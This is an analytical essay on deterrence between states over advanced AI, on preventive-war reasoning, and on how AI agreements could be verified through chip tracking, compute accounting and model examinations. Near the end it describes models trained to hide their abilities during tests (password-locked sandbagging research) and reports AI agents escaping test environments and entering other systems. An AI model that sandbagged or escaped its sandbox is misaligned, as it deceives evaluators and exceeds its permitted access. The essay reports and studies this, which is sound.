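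MIRI's other main objection is that the argument for inspections is circular. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections. But a state cannot credibly threaten to punish a rival for crossing a line if it cannot detect the crossing, and it would need inspections to detect it. The state could avoid this problem by demanding that the rival open its laboratories and threatening targets it can find, such as ordinary data centres or sites outside the AI industry, if the rival refuses. MIRI thinks such blackmail would be unprecedented and that states would have good reason to resist it.

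Hendrycks and Khoja describe a process that might avoid the circle. States would begin with the espionage and sabotage they can already carry out, and the resulting pressure would lead them towards verification. Spies provide some information before inspections begin, so states need not make threats in complete ignorance. But they would depend most on threats in the early years, when they knew the least about each other.

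They also say that a red line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody has drawn the exact line, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Laws likewise use vague words such as "reasonable" and still affect how people behave. These examples show that a vague line can deter, but in both, other people can find out what happened. Everyone notices a national blackout, and a court decides what was reasonable after hearing evidence of what someone did. In AI, the line would be vague and the conduct would also be hidden.

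Hendrycks and Khoja say that when other communication fails, an early act of sabotage can show a rival that it has gone too far. This works only if the rival realises it was sabotaged. Training runs often go wrong without sabotage, so the developers might restart the run without learning that they had crossed a line.

### Can the attacks work?

Rehman and two RAND colleagues, Karl Mueller and Mazarr, published another critique of MAIM, and Mazarr repeats its main points in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argued that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about the other side's progress would be too unreliable to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. A state that reached superintelligence before the attack might also be able to block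 it. They warned that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage is more practical than this. Leading developers need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres that would be hard to put underground because they are so large and hot. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. MIRI is more sceptical about what sabotage would achieve. It notes that the Stuxnet worm, which damaged centrifuges in Iran's uranium program, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. Developers can also restore a copy of a model saved before the sabotage. In war games about superintelligence that MIRI's essay describes, the American and Chinese sides repeatedly sabotaged each other, which slowed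 their projects but never stopped them.

If sabotage would only slow a state's project, the threat of it might not be enough reason to give the project up. The RAND critics add that a state would lose much the same thing by stopping its own program as by losing it to an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money protecting its data centres, and if it refused all talks and inspections, other states would have ample confirmation of its hostile intentions.

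Inferring aggression from a hardened AI facility is risky, because a company that fears thieves will also harden its buildings and keep strangers out. Mazarr recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening AI facilities because it would make a first strike less attractive. He argues that nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to disarm the other, and that MAIM reverses this by making the first strike official policy. Hardening that Mazarr would consider stabilising could therefore count as evidence of aggression under Hendrycks and Khoja's reasoning.

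There is also some tension within the RAND critique. If the attacks could not succeed, a well-informed government would not launch them, and there would be no hair trigger. The danger depends on leaders believing that an attack would work. Mueller similarly argues in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that leaders' beliefs about how close AGI is, and what it would do, matter more for stability than the facts.

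### Preventive war when a rival can arm in secret

Political scientists studied this problem long before MAIM. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that a state gaining power would like to promise its neighbour not to exploit its future strength, and the neighbour would like to accept, because both would rather avoid a war. But nothing would make the rising state keep that promise once it is stronger, so the neighbour may fight while it still can.

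Debs and Monteiro (2014) point out in *Known Unknowns* that most large, rapid shifts in power come from a decision to invest in weapons. Their model predicts peace if the other side can see that decision perfectly, because a state that knows investing would bring a preventive war does not invest. If the state can hide the investment, it may be tempted to finish the weapon before its rival can stop it. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence. Duck of Minerva, a blog on international relations, identifies the model's time lag as important because the investment changes the military balance only after a delay, during which an attack can still prevent the shift.

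In Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe's related model of nuclear proliferation, a program advances partly by chance, and an observing state receives imperfect intelligence about it over several periods. The observing state can tolerate a program that seems far from success and reconsider as new reports come in.

A simplified version of the decision fits in one inequality. A state expects to gain by attacking if

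p × s × L > C

where p is its belief that the rival has crossed the threshold, s is the chance that an attack would succeed, L is the loss that a successful attack would avert, and C is the cost of attacking. Suppose an attack costs 20, always succeeds and averts a loss of 100. The state then gains by attacking once p exceeds 20 percent. At 24 percent, the attack averts an expected loss of 24 at a cost of 20, so the state attacks, although there is a 76 percent chance that the rival had not crossed.

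The earlier figures for weak indicators also show how often each of Arnold's errors would occur. An analyst who starts at 5 percent passes the 20 percent mark only when all three indicators appear together. They do so in 7.2 percent of true cases (0.6 × 0.4 × 0.3) and 1.2 percent of false ones. An analyst who starts at 50 percent is above the mark whatever happens, because even when none of the indicators appears, the estimate is 27 percent. The table applies these rules to 2,000 cases, and compares them with a signal as reliable as the one in the nuclear example:

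| Starting belief and evidence | Justified attacks | Mistaken attacks | Crossings missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, weak indicators | 7 | 23 | 93 |
| 5%, test-like signal | 95 | Fewer than 1 | 5 |
| 50%, weak indicators | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 50%, test-like signal | 950 | Fewer than 1 | 50 |

The threat deters the rival only if holding back makes it much safer. The first analyst's government has a 7 percent chance of attacking if the rival crosses the threshold and a 1 percent chance if it does not, so the threat barely affects the rival's choice. The rival can expect the second analyst's government to attack either way, so it has nothing to gain from restraint. With a test-like signal, the chance of an attack by either government would be 95 percent if the rival crossed the threshold and 0.01 percent if it did not, despite the governments' different suspicions.

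A nuclear test usually comes too late for anyone to prevent the first bomb, so governments that considered attacking nuclear programs also had to rely on indirect evidence. The table overstates how useful a test is as a warning, because it assumes that the signal arrives while an attack can still avert the loss. An equivalent signal for AI would have to mark the start of recursion, since by the end it might be too late to avert the loss.

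### What the result depends on

The 20 percent mark comes entirely from the invented costs and benefits. Changing one or two of them at a time moves it a long way:

| Change to the example | Belief needed before attacking | Attack at 24%? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | Yes |
| The attack succeeds only half the time | 40% | No |
| Retaliation raises the cost to 60 | 60% | No |
| The attack only delays the rival and averts a loss of 30 | 67% | No |
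| The loss is 1,000 | 2% | Yes |
| Secret sabotage costs 2 and averts a loss of 20 | 10% | Yes |

Much of the dispute over MAIM is about which row is closest to reality. Its supporters describe a loss so large that a state should act on a slight suspicion. The RAND critics doubt that an attack would succeed. MIRI and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) expect an attack to slow progress without ending it. *Against racing to AGI* also finds the case for deterrence unclear because sabotage might lead to military escalation.

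The last row suggests that secret sabotage is more likely than open war. The attacker's expected loss is low enough that it could act on weak evidence, so it would make many mistakes. A government that used only the least severe attacks might consider those mistakes tolerable. But the victim would not know whether more attacks would follow, and if it retaliated, the attacker's actual loss would be well above 2.

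When a preventive attack is more likely to succeed, states are also more likely to launch one against a rival that is not arming. If success is certain, a state attacks once it sees a 20 percent chance that its rival is arming, which leaves an 80 percent chance that it is wrong. If the odds of success are even, it waits until that chance reaches 40 percent, and the chance of being wrong falls to 60 percent. Debs and Monteiro reach the same conclusion in their fuller model, where the rival chooses whether to arm. They illustrate the theory with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, though fear of Iraqi weapons was not the only motive for that war.

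The inequality also leaves out the choice to wait. Suppose conclusive evidence will soon arrive, and let w be the chance that an attack would still be possible then. A government that sees a 24 percent chance that its rival has crossed expects to gain 4 by attacking now. If it waits, it attacks only if the rival has crossed, and that attack gains 80, so its expected gain is 0.24 × 80 × w, or 19.2w. Waiting is better if w is above about 21 percent. At 86 percent, the second analyst's belief after seeing the three indicators, waiting is better only if w is above about 96 percent.

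This is why the length of a recursion matters so much to both sides of the argument. A doubtful government has time to keep watching if the recursion takes a year, but w may be close to zero if it takes a week. A long recursion helps only if something during it settles the question. A government that expects next month's evidence to be as ambiguous as this month's gains little by waiting.

### When doubt makes states cautious

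The inequality assumes that crossing the threshold always causes the loss. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) separates three things an adversary of the United States might doubt: that AI can give any state a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, and that it would use the advantage to threaten the adversary's survival. Suppose the 24 percent estimate covers only the second. If the adversary gives the first and third a 50 percent chance each, the chance of all three is 24 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6 percent. That is well below the 20 percent mark, so the adversary does not attack.

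Patell and Guest conclude that a moderate increase in confidence in the United States' good intentions might be enough to prevent a war, so it would not have to prove them beyond doubt. They also explain why even a moderate increase could be hard to achieve. Breaking a promise normally damages a government's reputation, but a government with overwhelming power might not care. Its leaders might also change, or become more aggressive as they got closer to dominance.

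The size of the loss is also uncertain. In the same collection as Mueller, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not let its owner safely attack a well-prepared nuclear power. The attacker would have to find submarines and mobile launchers, contend with decoys, and carry out an enormous operation it could never fully rehearse. The target could also deliver bombs by other means, such as undersea drones. If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed state that fell behind could still avoid being conquered, and would have less reason to start a war over AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) is more cautious about predicting what a superintelligence could do, and compares such speculation to that of gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

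Fearon also expects AI-assisted hacking to make armed forces less confident, because a general who suspects that an enemy has got into the command system cannot be sure that a complicated attack will go as planned. If both sides have similar abilities, this favours whichever side does not have to move first.

China might have a more practical reason to hold back from sabotage. Mueller suggests that it could let American companies reach AGI first, copy their methods, and try to apply the technology better. Sabotage would then damage work that China hoped to use. Mazarr wrote in early 2026 that neither government seemed to expect a single decisive moment. He expects superintelligence to arrive through a thousand small steps, at different times in different fields, with no single step giving either side a reason to start a war. By this argument, gradual progress is harder to detect, but missing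 any one step is also less dangerous.

The Cold War offers some support for caution. The United States did not attack the Soviet bomb program in the 1940s, when it alone had nuclear weapons, and its forecast of a Soviet bomb in mid-1953 gave officials a mistaken reason to think they had time. But Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the collection, cites the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962 as evidence that uncertainty is dangerous. She thinks the years before AGI arrives could be more dangerous than its arrival, and would shorten them by developing it quickly while letting rivals see benchmark results and the scale of training. Miles Brundage objects in his own chapter that fast competition leads developers to neglect safety. Kreps's example also shows that a visible test has limits, since the two sides could still misjudge each other's intentions in the Cuban crisis,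 thirteen years after the Soviet Union became a known nuclear power.

States also have options between attacking and doing nothing. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that does not know whether a rising one is hostile. The declining state can respond with limited containment, which reduces what a hostile state would gain by pretending to be friendly. Friendly behaviour then becomes better evidence of friendly aims, and the model predicts preventive war only when the declining state knows that the two sides' goals conflict. American controls on chip exports are a form of limited containment, though China may see them as proof of hostility. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack. In terms of the inequality, this would lower a rival's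 chance of success, so the rival would need to be more confident in its belief before attacking.

States can also respond to doubt by speeding up. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares a nuclear standoff with a race to AGI. In a nuclear standoff, a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive because the victim can retaliate. Under the model's assumptions about the AGI race, the winner dominates completely and an AI nobody controls ruins both sides, so holding back does not protect a state from the disaster. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published an essay describing the result as a "suicide region", in which both governments know the technology is unsafe but fear losing the race more.

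The conclusion depends on the loser getting almost nothing. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, questions whether either country could gain such a decisive lead when American and Chinese AI were probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. A government that cannot tell who is right may find it easier to speed up than to attack, because speeding up requires no evidence about the rival and invites no immediate retaliation. Its extra chips and secrecy would then give the rival more ambiguous evidence to interpret.

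## What can monitoring be built on instead?

Two governments that wanted to avoid both sabotage and an unrestrained race could agree to limit AI development, but each would need to verify that the other was complying. Because there is no explosion to detect, inspectors would have to track AI chips, find out what they were being used for, or test the finished models. Nuclear inspectors have done comparable work for decades under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, rather than the test ban.

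### Sensors or bookkeeping

A test ban relies on the International Monitoring System's sensors to detect explosions, and the country responsible for one cannot stop foreign stations from recording it. Safeguards rely instead on checking a state's records. As Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, the state declares how much nuclear material it has and where it keeps it. Inspectors then measure the material, compare buildings with their declared layouts, and keep the sites under surveillance. They treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb and try to notice if that much goes missing.

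Inspectors can report missing material or a refused visit as a definite event, though neither proves that a state is building a weapon. In 1992 North Korea declared about 90 grams of plutonium, but the International Atomic Energy Agency's measurements suggested that it had produced more. The agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, and North Korea refused. In April 1993, thirteen years before North Korea's first nuclear test, the agency's board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement. An AI agreement could create similar events, such as a chip missing from a count or a refused visit to a data centre. Baker and colleagues suggest that the rules could make refusal itself a violation.

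Baker found no known major failure in the strongest nuclear safeguards system that states have widely adopted, though a successful deception would still be unknown. An earlier system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb while inspectors were visiting its declared facilities, and governments then gave inspectors wider powers.

Nuclear safeguards are a better guide for monitoring AI than test detection, because a developer needs chips and buildings whether or not its work produces a detectable event. Chips are in some ways easier to track than uranium, since only a few factories make the best ones. But uranium enrichment leaves particles that inspectors can collect by wiping a surface, and chips keep no such trace of the models they have trained. The compute needed for a given AI capability has also been falling, while the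 amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays about the same from year to year.

### Finding the chips

Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips instead of relying on a search for secret data centres. In the simplest version, inspectors visit declared sites, count the chips and set up cameras to check that none leave. Inspectors could start at once if the host government let them in.

A chip could also prove roughly where it is. It would answer a coded message from a server at a known position, and the delay would set a limit on the distance. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. The chip would sign its reply with a secret key, but someone who extracted the key could put it in a device near the server and move the chip anywhere. Scher and Thiergart therefore think this method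 would probably need more secure chips.

Both methods need to start from a complete inventory. In the data cited earlier, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner. The other 4.5 million would fill 45 data centres of 100,000 chips each.

If Washington required a location feature in Nvidia's chips, it would not cover chips that China makes for itself. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that China had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200 as it tried to build its own chips. Inspectors would therefore need access to chip factories as well as data centres. Without that access, a government can look for suspicious purchases in customs records and bank transfers, but Wasil and colleagues point out that a state could avoid detection by using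 shell companies, older chips or local suppliers.

### Limits on training

An inventory puts a ceiling on a state's total computing power. Many proposals would also limit the amount of computation in any single training run. The European Union's AI Act already uses such a figure, though it brings extra duties instead of a ban. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common estimate of training computation is

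C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights the model uses for each piece of text and D is the number of pieces in its training data. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its weights at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion pieces, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU figure. The reasoning training that produced R1 added only about 5 percent to the chip-hours. A ban on runs above 10²⁵ operations would therefore have allowed both models. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, negotiators would have to lower the limit to about 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two years to hold back the same capability.

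To enforce a limit, inspectors would have to account for the chips' time. In what researchers call compute accounting, a data centre keeps a log of every job. Inspectors check that the logged jobs are genuine and that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden run. How exact the accounts must be depends on the size of the site. The table shows how much of 30 days' work at three sites would be enough to repeat DeepSeek's reported training:

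| Chips at the site | Chip-hours in 30 days | Share needed for V3 | Share needed for R1's reasoning training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 720,000 | More than the whole month | 20% |
| 10,000 | 7.2 million | 39% | 2% |
| 100,000 | 72 million | 3.9% | 0.2% |

Inspectors who could account for 97 percent of the time at the largest site could rule out a hidden training run as large as V3's, but the remaining 3 percent would still be enough to do R1's reasoning training about fifteen times. Nuclear inspectors have a similar difficulty at large plants that separate plutonium from used fuel. If a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1 percent measurement error is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs.

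### Checking the log

One way to check the log is to repeat some of the jobs and compare the results. Inspectors would not need to repeat many. Suppose that 0.2 percent of the entries are false, which is the share that hides R1's training at the largest site, and that repeating a false entry always exposes it. The chance that a random sample of m entries includes at least one false one is

1 − (1 − 0.002)ᵐ

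A sample of 300 entries would catch the deception 45 percent of the time, and a sample of 1,500 would catch it 95 percent of the time.

Rerunning a logged job might not expose a false entry. A developer could write code and data that pass the check but serve a different purpose, or log the same job twice after running it once. Chips can also give slightly different results when they repeat a calculation, so inspectors would have to control these differences or allow for them. Baker and colleagues outline ways to deal with each of these problems, but they list tests for deceptive code and data among the research still to be done. The two governments would also need somewhere to rerun the jobs, and Scher and Thiergart think it would be hard to set up a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak the code.

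Baker proposed using evidence from the chips themselves, drawing on a proposal by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit. Each chip would occasionally record a short code calculated from the weights it was working on. Inspectors would collect the codes from a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to show which declared training run had produced each one. A secret run would leave codes that matched none of the declared runs. Baker concluded that, with enough preparation, verifying large-scale training need not be harder than the nuclear verification that states had already achieved, and he estimated that direct inspection costs would be similar to those of nuclear safeguards or lower.

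Baker's conclusion applied to training on thousands of specialised chips. Post-training has since become more important, so the same system would now miss more. In a 2025 report that also leaves out smaller projects, Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checks on large-scale computing: security features in the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each layer is meant to detect violations even if the others fail. They judge that a state could probably get around the checks that use chips and devices until researchers make substantial progress on them.

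One such device, called FlexHEG, is a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip. It can save copies of the chip's memory or control which other chips it communicates with, and its casing can destroy the chip if someone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. They were less hopeful about classifying jobs by power draw alone, because a government could disguise its training. Temporary access to the code would help, since inspectors could learn what each kind of job looks like at that site.

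Another option is to restrict the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything outside. A connection of 10 megabits a second could carry a large volume of written answers to customers. Sending one byte for each of V3's 671 billion weights would take more than six days, and groups training a model together would have to exchange such data repeatedly. Compression could shorten the transfer, but the limit would still make very large runs slow and expensive. The limit would do little to prevent post-training. A single group of 128 chips could complete R1's reasoning training, which took 147,000 chip-hours, on its own in 48 days, provided the model fitted in its memory.

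### Asking the staff

People who work on a project can reveal things that no meter records, such as a new algorithm or a stolen set of weights. American financial regulators pay informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information. Wasil and colleagues cite a case in which three whistleblowers received $83 million after exposing how Merrill Lynch, an investment bank, misused customers' money. Wasil and colleagues also suggest interviewing AI staff regularly, because a government might stop employees from contacting inspectors on their own.

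The chance of a leak depends on how many people know the secret. If each of them independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, a project known to 200 people has an 87 percent chance of exposure that year, and one known to 20 people has an 18 percent chance. A state can protect a secret project by keeping the team small, and AI agents that take over engineers' work may make this easier. Inspectors also need other evidence to check what informants tell them, as the Curveball case showed.

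The table sets these methods against the routes to capability described earlier:

| Method | Could catch | Would probably miss | Readiness | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | Chips leaving for a secret site | What the chips are doing | Could start now | Entry to data centres |
| Chips that prove their location | Smuggling | Use of the chips, and chips without the feature | Needs more secure chips | Help from chip makers |
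| Accounting for chip time | Large training runs at declared sites | Small post-training runs and better scaffolding | Needs years of development | Logs, code and a trusted place to repeat jobs |
| Power meters | Undisguised pre-training | Reinforcement learning that resembles serving customers | Works in simulations | A meter at each site |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Large runs spread over many groups | Post-training within one group | Needs small changes to existing equipment | Entry to data centres, but not to code |
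| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any route, including theft and new algorithms | Projects that few people know about | Could start now | Safe contact with staff |
| National intelligence | Any route | Whatever the rival hides successfully | Already in use | No consent |

Methods that could start now depend on getting into buildings or on people's willingness to talk. Scher and Thiergart emphasise that physical access can often make up for missing technology. If Washington and Beijing wanted an agreement soon, they could start by letting inspectors in, but they would have to accept more intrusion than they might with better equipment.

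### Drawing the line early

Part of MIRI's objection to MAIM was that no one outside a laboratory can monitor the start of automated research. A state could set its red line earlier, at something outsiders can see, such as a stockpile of chips or a data centre above a certain size. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran worked this way. It capped uranium enrichment at 3.67 percent, far below the level needed for a bomb, and limited Iran's stock of enriched uranium and its number of centrifuges. The limits were meant to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for one weapon, so that other governments would have time to respond if Iran broke the agreement.

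A limit on chips buys time in the same way. The table shows how long a cluster of the largest permitted size would take to complete three training runs. The first two columns use the chip-hours that DeepSeek and Meta reported, and the last is a hypothetical run:

| Largest permitted cluster | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1-405B | Ten times Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips | 116 days | 3.5 years | 35 years |
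| 10,000 chips | 12 days | 128 days | 3.5 years |
| 100,000 chips | 28 hours | 13 days | 128 days |

With a limit of 10,000 chips, other governments would have about four months to notice a forbidden training run the size of Llama's. If training became three times as efficient every year, then after two years they would have about two weeks. The limit would also have to apply to groups of linked sites, or a state could combine several permitted clusters.

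An early red line is easier to monitor because it forbids more than the dangerous activity itself. Companies also use large data centres to answer customers' questions, run scientific simulations and train harmless models. A limit of 10,000 chips would force them to break up or close many of these sites. The country with the most chips would give up the most, so the United States would probably have less reason than China to accept the limit. Requiring slow links between groups of chips would be less disruptive, because companies could keep large sites open to serve customers, though they could not use them to train the largest models.

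Because the line is set early, crossing it would be much stronger evidence of a violation than of a bid for dominance. A government that finds 20,000 chips where the limit is 10,000 can be almost certain that someone broke the rule, but the owner may only have wanted to serve more customers. Bombing or sabotaging the site would therefore be hard to justify as a first response. Demanding an inspection or cutting off chip supplies would make more sense, and if the owner then refused to let inspectors in, other governments would have more reason for alarm.

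### An examination in place of an explosion

Inspectors could also create a substitute for the nuclear test explosion by testing AI models on an agreed date. Each country's developers would submit their best model, and inspectors would give all the models the same tests. Both governments would receive the results, so they would share a dated record of how the models performed. Negotiators would still have to agree on a threshold score, but not on a definition of AGI.

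Inspectors would first have to confirm they were testing the right model. A developer could publish a hash of its weights, the short code described earlier, and the testing computer could check that the model it was running had the same hash. If the developer had also recorded hashes during training and everyday use, inspectors could check that the developer had not prepared a weaker version for the test.

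The developer would not want inspectors to copy the weights, and the inspectors would not want the developer to see their test questions. The developer could train its next model on the questions, and some of them, about viruses or software flaws, might be dangerous to share. Scher and Thiergart propose using a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and hides each side's data from the other. Some Nvidia chips already have a version of this, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. Each government might also suspect that chips made in the other's country contained a backdoor. To reduce that risk, the governments could choose chips at random from a common batch and take some apart.

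The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe how inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz argue that nuclear verification succeeds because trained experts can check physical measurements against objective standards, and that AI has no comparable way to detect harmful behaviour in advance. Researchers are trying to work out from a model's weights how it reaches its answers, but their methods do not yet produce conclusions that all experts would accept.

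A test score is a measurement too, but the model can influence it. A developer might train its model to do badly whenever it recognises a test. Inspectors could counter this by briefly training the model themselves. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide their abilities unless a prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good examples of the hidden skill was often enough to restore it without the password. The method was less reliable without good examples, and inspectors would have none for a skill that no human has. They would also need permission to change the model's weights, which is more access than they need to ask it questions.

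The hardest problem is a model that the developer never submits. To guard against this, inspectors would have to combine the examination with compute accounting, checking that every large run on the chips produced a model they had tested. The developer could then build a hidden model only with chip time missing from the accounts, plus whatever it had stolen or trained at undeclared sites. These resources could be enough for a short round of post-training on a model that had just passed, so inspectors would have to repeat the tests often.

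The examination would also give both sides accurate information about who was ahead. That could calm a government that had overestimated its rival but alarm one that had underestimated it. A country that expected to do badly might refuse to take part or try sabotage beforehand. The two governments might prefer to learn only whether each model exceeded an agreed danger level, which would reveal less about the size of the lead.

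### What governments can demand at home

Governments have recently gained more access to the companies within their reach. In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so a foreign government could not rely on it as proof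 that anyone had tested a model thoroughly.

Several American states require companies to report serious incidents. California's law, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report and protects whistleblowers. From January 2027, New York will give developers with annual revenue above $500 million only 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Both states also require developers to publish safety frameworks. Illinois will add yearly independent audits in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

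Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission's powers would be weakest during development, when a rival would most want to know what a model can do.

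Through these rules, a government learns about the companies under its control. Washington cannot order a laboratory in Beijing to hand over an unreleased model, and California cannot make it report an accident. The EU can examine a Chinese model that a company offers in Europe, but not one that a Chinese agency keeps for its own use. An American law may even reveal more to Beijing about American companies than to Washington about Chinese ones, because anyone can read a published safety framework.

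Domestic rules could still help prepare for an international agreement. Baker observes that every strong nuclear verification system grew out of a weaker one. The United States and the Soviet Union, for instance, accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. If companies get used to keeping logs and admitting auditors at home, extending these practices to foreign inspectors may be easier. But a rival cannot trust evidence from an auditor who reports to the company's own government.

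### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a new AI dialogue, with a session due by November, and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House's statement, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, which is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, so the agreement is not limited to systems far beyond human ability.

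In mid-November the two governments had still not said who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what should happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). EconoTimes also reported that an OpenAI model had entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise in June. It is unclear from public statements whether a similar intrusion into a Chinese or American system would call for a warning. The channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but the country that had the accident would decide what to disclose.

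Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they had discussed SI and thought it good to have "minimum guardrails", but had not defined the minimum, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said that day that he would not allow strong regulations meant to control and suppress the technology. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and wanted AI to remain under human control.

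The next day Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself. Neither Bessent nor Xinhua reported any discussion of inspections, shared data or another way to verify a promise, though the leaders may have discussed verification privately. Nine days after the summit, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

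The military promise would be particularly hard to check. From outside, an attack that an officer approved looks the same as one that software launched alone, and programmers can remove an approval step without changing the weapon. Inspectors with access to the software would still have to confirm that the armed forces used the same version in a war. An officer who approved every recommendation within seconds would satisfy the wording of the promise but exercise little control.

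Researchers from both countries are working on verification, which the leaders left out. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published five days after the summit, argue that verification could widen the range of AI risks on which the two countries can cooperate. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that cooperation might start with exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could get in the way. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips.
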